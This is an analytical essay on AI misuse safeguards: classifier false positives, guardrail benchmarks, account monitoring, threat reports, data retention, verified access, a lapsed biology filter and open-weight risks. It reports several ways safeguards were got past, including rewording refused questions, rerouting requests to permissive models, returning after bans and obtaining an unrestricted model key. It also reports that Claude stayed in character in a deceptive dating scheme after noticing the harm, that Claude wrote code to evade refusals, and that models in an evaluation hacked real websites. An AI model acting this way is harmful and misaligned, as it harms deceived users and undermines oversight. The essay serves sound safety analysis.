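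"False positive" is ambiguous. A vaccine researcher would consider any block on honest work an error. The system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic blocks virology on purpose, so blocking the researcher's virology questions doesn't count as a false positive. This is how Anthropic can list biology among the areas with its lowest false positive rates as of September, while advising professional biologists not to rely on Fable.

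The near-zero refusal figures come from tests of the model without its filters. Anthropic sent each model harmful and harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. It tested each model both by itself and in the Claude app, where a system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely: alone | Harmless requests refused: alone | Harmful requests answered unsafely: in the app | Harmless requests refused: in the app |
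|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

The standing instructions cut Fable 5.1's unsafe answers from 53 in 1,000 to about 5, and caused it to refuse about 3 harmless requests in 1,000. Compared with Fable 5 in the app, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests and gave about as many unsafe answers, so it became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more permissive. The grading was deliberately strict. Many of the answers marked unsafe came from conversations about illegal drugs where the model discouraged use but gave too much detail.

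In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5.1's filters flagged essentially all the harmful examples. They blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5's filters did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic identified defensive sessions by having a language model judge a sample of real traffic, so this result depends partly on that model's errors. In a separate test, the security company Gray Swan had an automated attacker try to get useful information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use requests. The attacker succeeded on two of the dual-use requests and none of the harmful ones.

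Outsiders can measure false positives too. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used harmless multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects and counted how many the filter blocked, with Opus 4.8 as a control. Its main caveat is that Anthropic can retune the filter at any time without changing the model, so this and any similar measurement may soon be out of date.

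Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. It still redirects a large share of dual-use biology requests, including those about drug design, and Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations doing security or biomedical research to the company's expanded verification programmes.

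### Comparing filters at different levels of strictness

A company choosing a filter needs to know how often it misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested several filters on 7,232 requests from three public collections. One collection contains real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. Another includes 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, like a programmer's question about killing a frozen program.

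Some filters caught more harmful requests than others but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single filter is best. It recommends stricter filters for medical tools and child safety, and more permissive ones for creative tools and ordinary chat. It ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the filters, but says it did the analysis independently. Even in the collection with 7% toxic messages, harmful requests are 7,000 times as common as in the example of 100 million requests, so a filter's flags would be right much less often in that example than in the test.

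*FlexGuard* examines what happens when a company changes how strict its rules are. The researchers sorted 4,000 requests and answers into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. Strict rules allow only benign content, moderate rules also allow low-severity content, and loose rules forbid only the top two levels. The researchers tuned each dedicated filter's cut-off separately for each set of rules, and gave GPT-5 the rules as written instructions. The table shows F1 scores for requests.

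| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |

Qwen3Guard's score drops 16 points between strict and loose rules, and FlexGuard's drops 6. Some of this comes from base rates, since half of the items break the strict rules but only a quarter break the loose ones. A filter that made errors on 10% of both harmful and harmless items would score 90 under the strict rules and 82 under the loose ones, even though its error rates stayed the same. Llama Guard 3's score under strict rules is also less impressive than it looks, because a filter that flagged every item would also score 66.7.

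FlexGuard scores severity from 0 to 100. A company can block anything scoring at least 20 under strict rules, 40 under moderate rules or 60 under loose ones, or use a small set of labelled examples to find a better cut-off. To train the filter, the researchers had a larger model score examples against a written scale, then adjusted the scores to agree with existing safe and unsafe labels. The filter's average performance score on requests was 82 with this method, compared with 64 when it was trained only on the safe and unsafe labels, without the information about severity.

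The severity scores are imperfect, since the larger model agreed with human annotators on only about 72% of requests even after the adjustment. The tests were also only in English and covered general harms such as violence, hate and privacy, so they provide little evidence of how well a filter could rank questions about viruses or exploits.

A cut-off based on severity also ignores how likely a request is to be harmful, though the rule for setting a threshold depends on both. A question about growing a dangerous virus could be extremely serious even if nearly everyone who asks it is a scientist. The cut-off with the best F1 score may not have the lowest expected cost either, because F1 ignores how much worse one kind of error may be than the other.

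### The loss to doctors, researchers and defenders

Blocking a doctor's question about a blood test prevents almost no harm. The best defence of the original filter is that a crude block let everyone else use Fable 5 weeks or months earlier, while doctors still got an answer from a capable model. That was a reasonable temporary measure, but it became harder to justify once Anthropic had a filter that could tell such questions from harmful ones.

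Researchers lose more from false positives because the stronger model's advantage is greatest in their work. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target did so, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. Opus 5 came out after the hypothesis comparisons, so the current gap may be smaller. But if fallback delays a useful medicine, the harm from a false positive includes patients' deaths as well as researchers' lost time.

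Anthropic accepts this loss because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Suppose the filter redirects a million honest research requests a year, and each would have been worth €20 more with the better model. The yearly loss is €20 million. If an engineered epidemic would cost €1 trillion, the filter is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 1 in 50,000. If each request would have been worth €2,000 more, the filter would have to lower that chance by more than 1 in 500.

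Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 50,000 in the risk of an epidemic, so the choice rests on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, citing its weak original ideas and mistakes that take expertise to catch. It kept the block on dual-use research anyway because it was uncertain and the model's abilities were advanced. Critics can fairly call that a heavy burden to impose for a danger that Anthropic did not find in its own tests. The argument for the block is that a company can loosen a filter later, but can't take back help it has already given to someone making a weapon.

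The case for a wide margin is weaker for defensive security work. Criminals already had other models that could speed up attacks, and defenders could have fixed many of the weaknesses that criminals exploited in the autumn of 2026. Slowing down repairs therefore does immediate harm. But hacking is profitable, so harmful requests are probably more common than in biology, and a larger share of the filter's flags will be right. This is a stronger reason to block requests for working exploits than to block requests to write secure code.

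False positives can also weaken the protection that moderation provides. The Executive Brief warns that repeated blocks lead people to find workarounds or stop using the model. Blocking a defender does little for safety if they then move to a model with weaker safeguards, and when biologists learn to reword honest questions until they pass, attackers doing the same become harder to recognise. Verified access can reduce these problems without changing the threshold for everyone else, because a request from a vetted researcher is less likely to be harmful than the same request from a stranger.

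## Harm spread over many requests and accounts

Even a filter that judged every request correctly would miss some harm, because a harmful project can consist entirely of requests that are harmless by themselves. For example, someone might ask for a thank-you letter from a children's charity, a web page that accepts donations, and a polite reply to a donor who wants a receipt. Real charities need all of these, so no single request would reveal that the charity doesn't exist and that the answers will be used for fraud.

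Each request can add less expected harm than the tolerance in the earlier formula, while the whole set adds more. If ten requests each add €100 of expected harm and the tolerance is €500, a filter should allow each one, even though together they add €1,000. The total can be far larger if the answers are useful only in combination.

### Ordinary requests in real cases

AI companies publish threat reports on misuse they have found and tried to stop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describe some projects made up largely of ordinary requests.

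| Project | What the separate requests looked like | Where the purpose was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Buying goods for Russian government and defence customers (Anthropic) | Price quotes, tender documents, supplier searches | Briefings to the buyer's director about avoiding European trade controls |
| Running more than 20 dating apps with AI personas posing as people (Anthropic) | Chat in character, as in a companion app | The apps' advertising and developer documents |
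| Spreading political content through fake personas (OpenAI) | Code to automate logins, removing links, formatting worksheets | Work reports that the users asked ChatGPT to polish |

The dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks and reached at least 25,000 people. According to Anthropic, the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. These included some in which a user disclosed a serious illness.

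Agents make this kind of harm more common. A person who once asked ten questions can now give one instruction, and the agent carries out hundreds of steps that also occur in honest work, such as listing files or logging in to a server. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report, AI did or coordinated the work while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a similar shift in November, from simple prompts to groups of agents that act on their own.

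Agents also help the provider, because a long session records the instruction, the steps and the results together. When someone asks a few questions and then does the work alone, the provider sees only fragments of it.

### Checking conversations and accounts

The simplest improvement is to check the whole conversation. This needs only text the provider already processes to write the next answer, so the provider doesn't have to keep it after the conversation ends. The check fails when the user starts a new conversation, which begins without any history.

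A little probability shows how much that history is worth. Let $o_0$ be the odds that a user is malicious before they type anything, and suppose that request $i$ is $L_i$ times as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds after $n$ requests are

$$o_n = o_0 \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_n$$

Suppose the odds that a user is malicious start at 1 to 100,000, and a malicious user is twice as likely as an honest one to send each request. One request raises the odds only to 2 to 100,000. Twenty requests multiply them by about a million, to about 10 to 1. But if the user splits those requests evenly between four conversations, the odds based on any one conversation are only about 1 to 3,000.

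Real requests are not independent. A professional security tester who asks the first of those questions will probably ask the other 19 too, so the later ones add much less evidence than the formula implies. Account monitoring is therefore better at finding combinations of requests that honest people rarely need than at judging a long run of similar requests.

The provider has to store information about an account to connect its conversations. It can keep every message for a fixed period, or have a model write and update a summary of the account's activity. A summary takes less work to check, but it may leave out a detail that becomes important later, such as the letter from the charity. Summaries can also be useful after a ban. Anthropic wrote one for each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned to improve its detectors.

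How long a provider stores conversations limits what either method can find. If a project takes six months and the provider deletes everything after 30 days, no check can cover more than about a sixth of it. Keeping summaries for longer would help, but it would also preserve the gist of private conversations after the provider had deleted the text.

For Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from other conversations and gave more of that context to the systems that monitor high-risk users. It also trained the model itself to apply a stricter refusal boundary to higher-risk accounts.

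### How an account comes to be rated higher risk

OpenAI doesn't explain in either of its announcements about these measures what evidence leads to a higher-risk rating, how long the rating lasts or how a user can challenge it. Earlier flags and links to banned accounts would be obvious evidence. Keeping the exact criteria private makes sense, since attackers would adjust to them. But a company could tell users that their account is restricted and let them appeal without revealing how it reached the decision.

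The base-rate problem applies to accounts as well as requests, so most accounts rated higher-risk are likely to be honest. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its rating system rates 800 of those as higher-risk but also gives that rating to one in every 1,000 honest accounts. About 10,000 honest accounts would then be rated higher-risk, more than nine in ten of all accounts with that rating.

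Under OpenAI's approach, those people lose help with dual-use work, so the rating affects a security tester far more than someone who uses the model to plan meals. A tester who doesn't know about the rating may also reword a refused request and try again, which could look like an attempt to get around the safeguards and keep the rating in place. OpenAI warns that its extra checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Still, when the evidence is weak, a stricter boundary is more proportionate than a ban.

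### Linking accounts

People can spread a project over several accounts as well as several conversations. A company can connect those accounts by comparing sign-up details, payment methods, network addresses and the timing of activity. Most of this information is about the account, so the company can often use it without reading any messages. Anthropic says it often finds accounts like those behind the dating apps through general checks for account abuse, because most of those accounts belong to known reseller networks.

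The largest recent example involved distillation. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy the abilities of the model behind ChatGPT. On average, each account made up less than a hundredth of one percent of the campaign, so even a thorough review of one account would not have shown how large the campaign was.

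Links between requests or accounts can mislead, however. Students at one university may share a network address without knowing one another, and a single account may serve many people. Anthropic found one account that had been used to help write a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A summary of that account would combine their activity as if it came from one person.

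Thieves can also use an honest customer's account. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google in which an intruder entered a victim's cloud system and switched on AI services there. An account's good history doesn't protect against this kind of misuse, and suspending the account cuts off the victim as well as the thief.

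### The chikungunya case

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed study would alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, to learn how it spreads and evades immunity. Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, is dual use. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

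The filter had blocked every exchange connected with the application, so a company that only checked requests would have stopped there. Anthropic's investigators continued because the combination of the research and the institute worried them. They found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store requests or answers. It also sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse.

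Human investigators can use evidence that a filter doesn't have, such as what an institute does and who funds it. But they need stored messages and account records, and they can examine only a few cases. Anthropic says the request would normally have gone through the platform, which suggests that this one did not. If so, the investigation may have depended partly on luck.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic, and warned other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models, because the developers presented this routing as a way to reduce needless refusals. Claude also helped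 edit material from the chikungunya project, and this material emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost.

The case is good evidence that people wanted a US model's help with worrying research and went to some trouble to get it, but not that they were building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and it withheld their names and institutions because identifying them could put them at risk.

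### Suspensions and warnings

A ban interrupts misuse but often doesn't end it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban. To recognise a returning user, a company has to keep some record of the banned account. OpenAI both banned existing accounts and blocked new registrations when it acted against scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations more broadly shuts out more honest new users.

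Warnings to other companies matter because no single provider sees all of an attacker's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely stick to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. In the dating-app case, Claude wrote the conversations, while other companies' models suggested replies for paid workers and made the profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies and published the web domains and a network address that the operation used.

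Technical details like these are easy to share without exposing anyone's conversations, but an operator can replace a domain in an afternoon. A description of how the operation worked stays useful for longer, but it is harder to act on because another company still has to find matching behaviour among its own users and decide whether that behaviour is innocent.

### What the threat reports cover

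Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from hacking and fraud to surveillance and biology. The users included suspected state-backed groups, criminals after money, spyware sellers, state propaganda institutions and people with political motives. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

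Anthropic judges uplift in the hacking cases by how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic has no comparison group, so readers must rely on the investigators' view of how long this would have taken without Claude.

OpenAI's October report describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the Russian operators set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, so AI made some of the work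 easier rather than giving the operators a new ability.

Google can also detect misuse by investigating break-ins. For its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on break-ins that Google's Mandiant division had investigated, as well as on activity in Gemini, Google's own model. Evidence from a break-in can reveal that attackers used another company's model, which Gemini's records could not. In connection with the report, Google announced that it had for the first time identified a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown flaw) that it believes attackers developed with AI.

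None of these reports gives an overall rate of misuse. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical. The 832 bans for cyber misuse cover only the misuse Anthropic caught, and calculating a rate would also require the number of users and the number of attackers it missed.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, which is the closest thing to a survey. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Because the search began with institutions that already worried Anthropic, the results are weak evidence about biologists in general.

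The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues that readers should neither dismiss Anthropic's findings nor overreact to them. It describes Anthropic's detection and disruption of the misuse as the most encouraging part. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a company can't report operations it never noticed, and the chikungunya platform soon recovered from its disruption.

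### Data retention and privacy

Most checks that look beyond one conversation require the provider to store what people write. According to a notice from Anthropic, its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mainly affected organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic's policy for what it calls Covered Models applies the rule wherever these models are available, including on other companies' clouds. Amazon's cloud service enforces this by blocking requests to any model that requires storage if the customer has chosen zero retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

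The privacy objection to data retention is strongest for customers such as hospitals and law firms, which hold information about people who never agreed to share it with an AI company. Thieves can steal stored text, courts can demand it and employees can read it. Nearly everyone who bears these risks is honest. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses complained the requirement made it difficult to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information.

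Anthropic argues that some misuse is visible only as a pattern across requests. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes it as saying that these models need safeguards that work over "a retained window of usage data", for example to detect state-sponsored misuse or repeated attempts to get past the filters. In its threat report, Anthropic adds that a filter can't reliably identify intent in highly technical biology, so safe access also depends on knowing who the user is and keeping enough data to notice misuse.

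The chikungunya case partly supports this reply. The platform used zero data retention to hide its users' work, and after the bans those users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. But the filter blocked the original request without needing any history. The 30-day rule also didn't apply to Claude models released before Fable 5, so it would not have covered any model the platform could use in May. The case supports checking who gets zero retention more than it supports storing every customer's data.

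In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a compromise meant to give customers the privacy of zero retention while letting Anthropic look for misuse. The data stays on the customer's own servers or with certain cloud providers. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, Covered Models such as Fable 5.1 still require 30-day retention unless Anthropic has authorised an exception, so the headline of Willing's article overstates the change when it says that Anthropic dropped the requirement. Customers can turn retention on for a single workspace, which lets them keep their most confidential work on other models.

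Storing the data with the customer reduces what a thief could steal from Anthropic, and it should work well for a hospital whose staff might misuse the model. It works less well when the customer is the suspect, as the chikungunya platform was, unless something prevents the customer from deleting or altering the records. Accounts at different companies could also be harder to link, because no one would hold all the messages.

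## Users and models the filters do not cover

A filter can act only on the requests that reach it. Providers lift some filters for people they have vetted. By mistake, Anthropic's biology filters did not cover traffic from about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the company that built the model never receives the requests.

### How verified access works

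Under verified access, a provider checks who the user is and what the work is for, then lightens the restrictions in that field.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It aimed to give defenders time to find and fix software flaws before models of similar ability reached attackers or the general public. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, which had to meet security requirements before joining, and this brought the total to roughly 200. Mythos 5 then replaced Mythos Preview in the programme.

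Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for security teams working on systems they are authorised to protect. In August it offered lighter restrictions only on Opus and Sonnet models. By November, teams could also apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Mythos-class models with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and announced in September that it had enrolled the first participants, but did not say how many. All safeguards outside the life sciences stay in place, so if a vetted biologist asks for help breaking into a server, the same filters apply as for any other user.

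OpenAI also handles access for cybersecurity and biology separately. It first opened Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to admit more defenders through Daybreak Blue, where the model completes most requests for proof-of-concept exploits. For biology, OpenAI runs an access programme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. Before granting access, it considers an institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though the model still blocks some content.

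### What defenders and scientists gain

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. The evidence is more detailed for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately. Those scans, run with Mythos Preview, produced 23,019 reported flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical by the model's estimate. Anthropic says independent security firms, or in a few cases its own staff, carefully checked 1,752 of those 6,202.

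They found that 1,587 of the reports (90.6%) described real flaws and that 1,094 (62.4%) described flaws of high or critical severity. The remaining real flaws, found in more than a quarter of the reports, were less serious than the model had estimated. If the unchecked reports are similar, the full set contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Someone still has to repair the flaws. If two volunteers maintain a mail program, receive 100 valid reports and can fix five a week, the last repair comes after 20 weeks. An attacker who gets a comparable model in week ten will find half of the flaws still unrepaired. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a $35 million fund to help projects patch their software. But the fund pays in Claude credits. Claude can find more flaws and draft more patches, but it doesn't give the volunteers more time to review them.

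How much scientists gain from verified access depends partly on how much better the restricted model is than the alternative. Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.2 and for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test | 76.3% | 67.6% |

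Mythos 5.2 is only 2.5 points ahead of Opus on a protein design test, so a drug developer might get most of the benefit from an Opus model with lighter filters. The small gap also weakens the case for treating Mythos as much more dangerous than Opus in this kind of work, though one protein test is weak evidence about virology, which worries Anthropic more.

In August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 one-year seats, free or at a discount (*Expanding our support for scientists*). The seats lower the price of Claude but do not replace verification. If a virologist used one, Fable would still send their research questions to an Opus model.

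### Unequal access, impostors and stolen keys

Smaller and foreign organisations tend to get access later. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than fifteen countries. But when the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access only for a set of US organisations, and Mythos 5.1 also launched only to US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to give others access.

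A hospital in Portugal benefits when an American company fixes a flaw in software they both use, but this doesn't help with the booking system the hospital's own staff wrote. Early access can also distort competition. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while a rival outside the programme has to use a weaker or more heavily filtered model.

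These are good reasons to admit more people, but a programme also becomes more attractive to impostors as it grows. An attacker who passes the vetting no longer has to get every request past a filter.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a model's ordinary users is malicious. Among applicants to a programme with lighter restrictions, suppose the share is 1 in 1,000, because attackers have more reason than most people to apply. If vetting turns away 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, then out of 100,000 applicants it admits 10 attackers and about 94,900 honest people. About 1 in 9,500 participants is therefore malicious, so even after effective vetting, attackers are about ten times as common in the programme as among ordinary users.

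Under the earlier rule, answering these participants is worthwhile if the harm from helping one attacker is less than about 9,500 times the benefit to one honest user. Many requests for exploits would probably meet that condition, but a request that could help cause an epidemic would not. This is a reason to vet biologists more strictly and to keep some blocks even for those who are approved.

Genuine credentials also prove less in biology. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In one case, the problem was the pairing of chikungunya research with a military institute, which a check of the applicants' degrees would not have revealed.

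A provider therefore has to judge institutions as well as people. The US government can help, because it has intelligence about foreign weapons programmes that no AI company could gather. But this gives one government influence over which of the world's scientists can use the best models.

Vetting also fails if the wrong person gets hold of a vetted user's login. Suppose 200 organisations each have 50 accounts, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. The provider should then expect ten of the 10,000 accounts to be stolen each year, even if every organisation is honest.

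thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts a related incident. A small number of contractors exploited a weakness to obtain a key for Mythos Preview, which let them converse with the model without restriction. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons and worries more that they used it for distillation.

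Tools that return only one kind of result limit the damage from stolen access. A thief who gets into a company's Claude Security account may see flaws in that company's code, but doesn't get a general hacking assistant.

Logs help too, but some of the vetted customers with the lightest filters leave very few. Eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are ready.

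### Eleven months without biology filters

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and use the results to improve the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 14, 2026 disclosed that the company's biology filters had not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses for this work. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026.

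*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) traces the error to a flag on the traffic that was meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so anything the filters would have caught went through and "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". If the flag had turned off only the blocking, a stream of alerts from the contractors' platforms might have exposed the mistake within days.

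Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have gotten a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, for example to do red teaming.

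The contractors' models may still have refused some dangerous requests, because the flag turned off only the filters around them. But people who rate answers may work with model versions that haven't finished their safety training, and red-teamers are paid to get past refusals.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

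| Source of the high-risk transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Others | 62 |

The result is fairly reassuring, since 62 is a tiny number compared with 133 million exchanges. But an attacker would probably have come in as a red-teamer rather than through an ordinary rating job, and their transcripts would have looked like normal red teaming, because asking for dangerous answers was the job. Anthropic can't rule out misuse from the transcripts, because they don't show what red-teamers did with the answers. Like any filter, the review could also miss questions that were worded innocently.

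Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk as a result, but not above "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade" in the category for known chemical and biological weapons, meaning that Anthropic now judges its February position less favourably than it did at the time. thezvi summarises Anthropic's overall view of biological risk as low but not negligible, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks that is reasonable for now.

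The new estimate also reflects concern about undiscovered gaps. An error that lasted eleven months and affected 50,000 people makes it more likely that there are others. thezvi points to a separate failure, an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past activity.

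Average detection rates can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests it reads, but 2% of all traffic bypasses it. If harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic, the filter still catches 93.1% of them. If attackers learn about the unfiltered route and all switch to it, the filter catches none.

A provider could look for such gaps by regularly sending a harmless test message, designed to trigger the filter, through every route to the model. If the message gets an ordinary answer and no alert, the filter isn't running on that route. The test can't find gaps in routes the provider forgets to include, but it is much easier than measuring how well the filter judges difficult requests. A weekly test on the contractors' platforms would probably have found the gap in May 2025.

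### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. When a developer publishes the weights, people can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but a user can remove them with further training. The developer can't read the requests, ban a user or withdraw the model, so only safeguards it builds in before release can last.

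In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months on a general index of ability. Because that average covers many kinds of task, the lag in a particular skill, such as exploiting software flaws, may be much longer or shorter.

Distillation can shorten the lag, and anyone who copies a closed model this way can publish the copy without comparable safeguards. Distillers had extracted Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of that reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from doing this. A filter that blocks exploits protects less if people can copy the general programming skill behind them through ordinary requests.

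Before publishing a model, a developer can try to find out how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its open models of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained version still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. The test is useful because it measures what a skilled attacker could get from the model rather than what the model does as released. But training methods improve, so someone may get more out of the same weights a year later.

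### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data and training several models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. Their filter was a cascade, like those that moderate requests, and it took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

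Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects without hurting their performance on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models further on biothreat-related text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier methods, designed to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps.

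Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and the models' accuracy above random guessing on questions about it fell by 33%. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so a model that had scored 34% would drop to about 31%. Accuracy on harmless subjects did not noticeably fall. The two studies used different models and tests, so comparing their results doesn't show which filter was better.

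The most serious limit is that a model can use information it never learned in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models could still use dangerous material when someone put it in the prompt, and a search tool could supply it too. Removing a paper from the training data therefore helps more against a novice who doesn't know which paper to look for than against an expert who already has it.

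Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A recipe for a particular toxin may appear in a few thousand documents that a model can do without. But skill at finding software flaws comes largely from reading a lot of ordinary code, and a model trained without that code would be a poor programmer. In biology, a much more capable model may be able to work out some missing facts from textbooks, and we can't learn from tests on small models how often this would happen. Filtering does nothing about open models that people have already downloaded.

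### What a delay is worth

When open models already do a particular task well, strict filters on a closed model achieve little except annoying honest users, because attackers can download an open model instead. Company frameworks give this argument some weight in their clauses on marginal risk.

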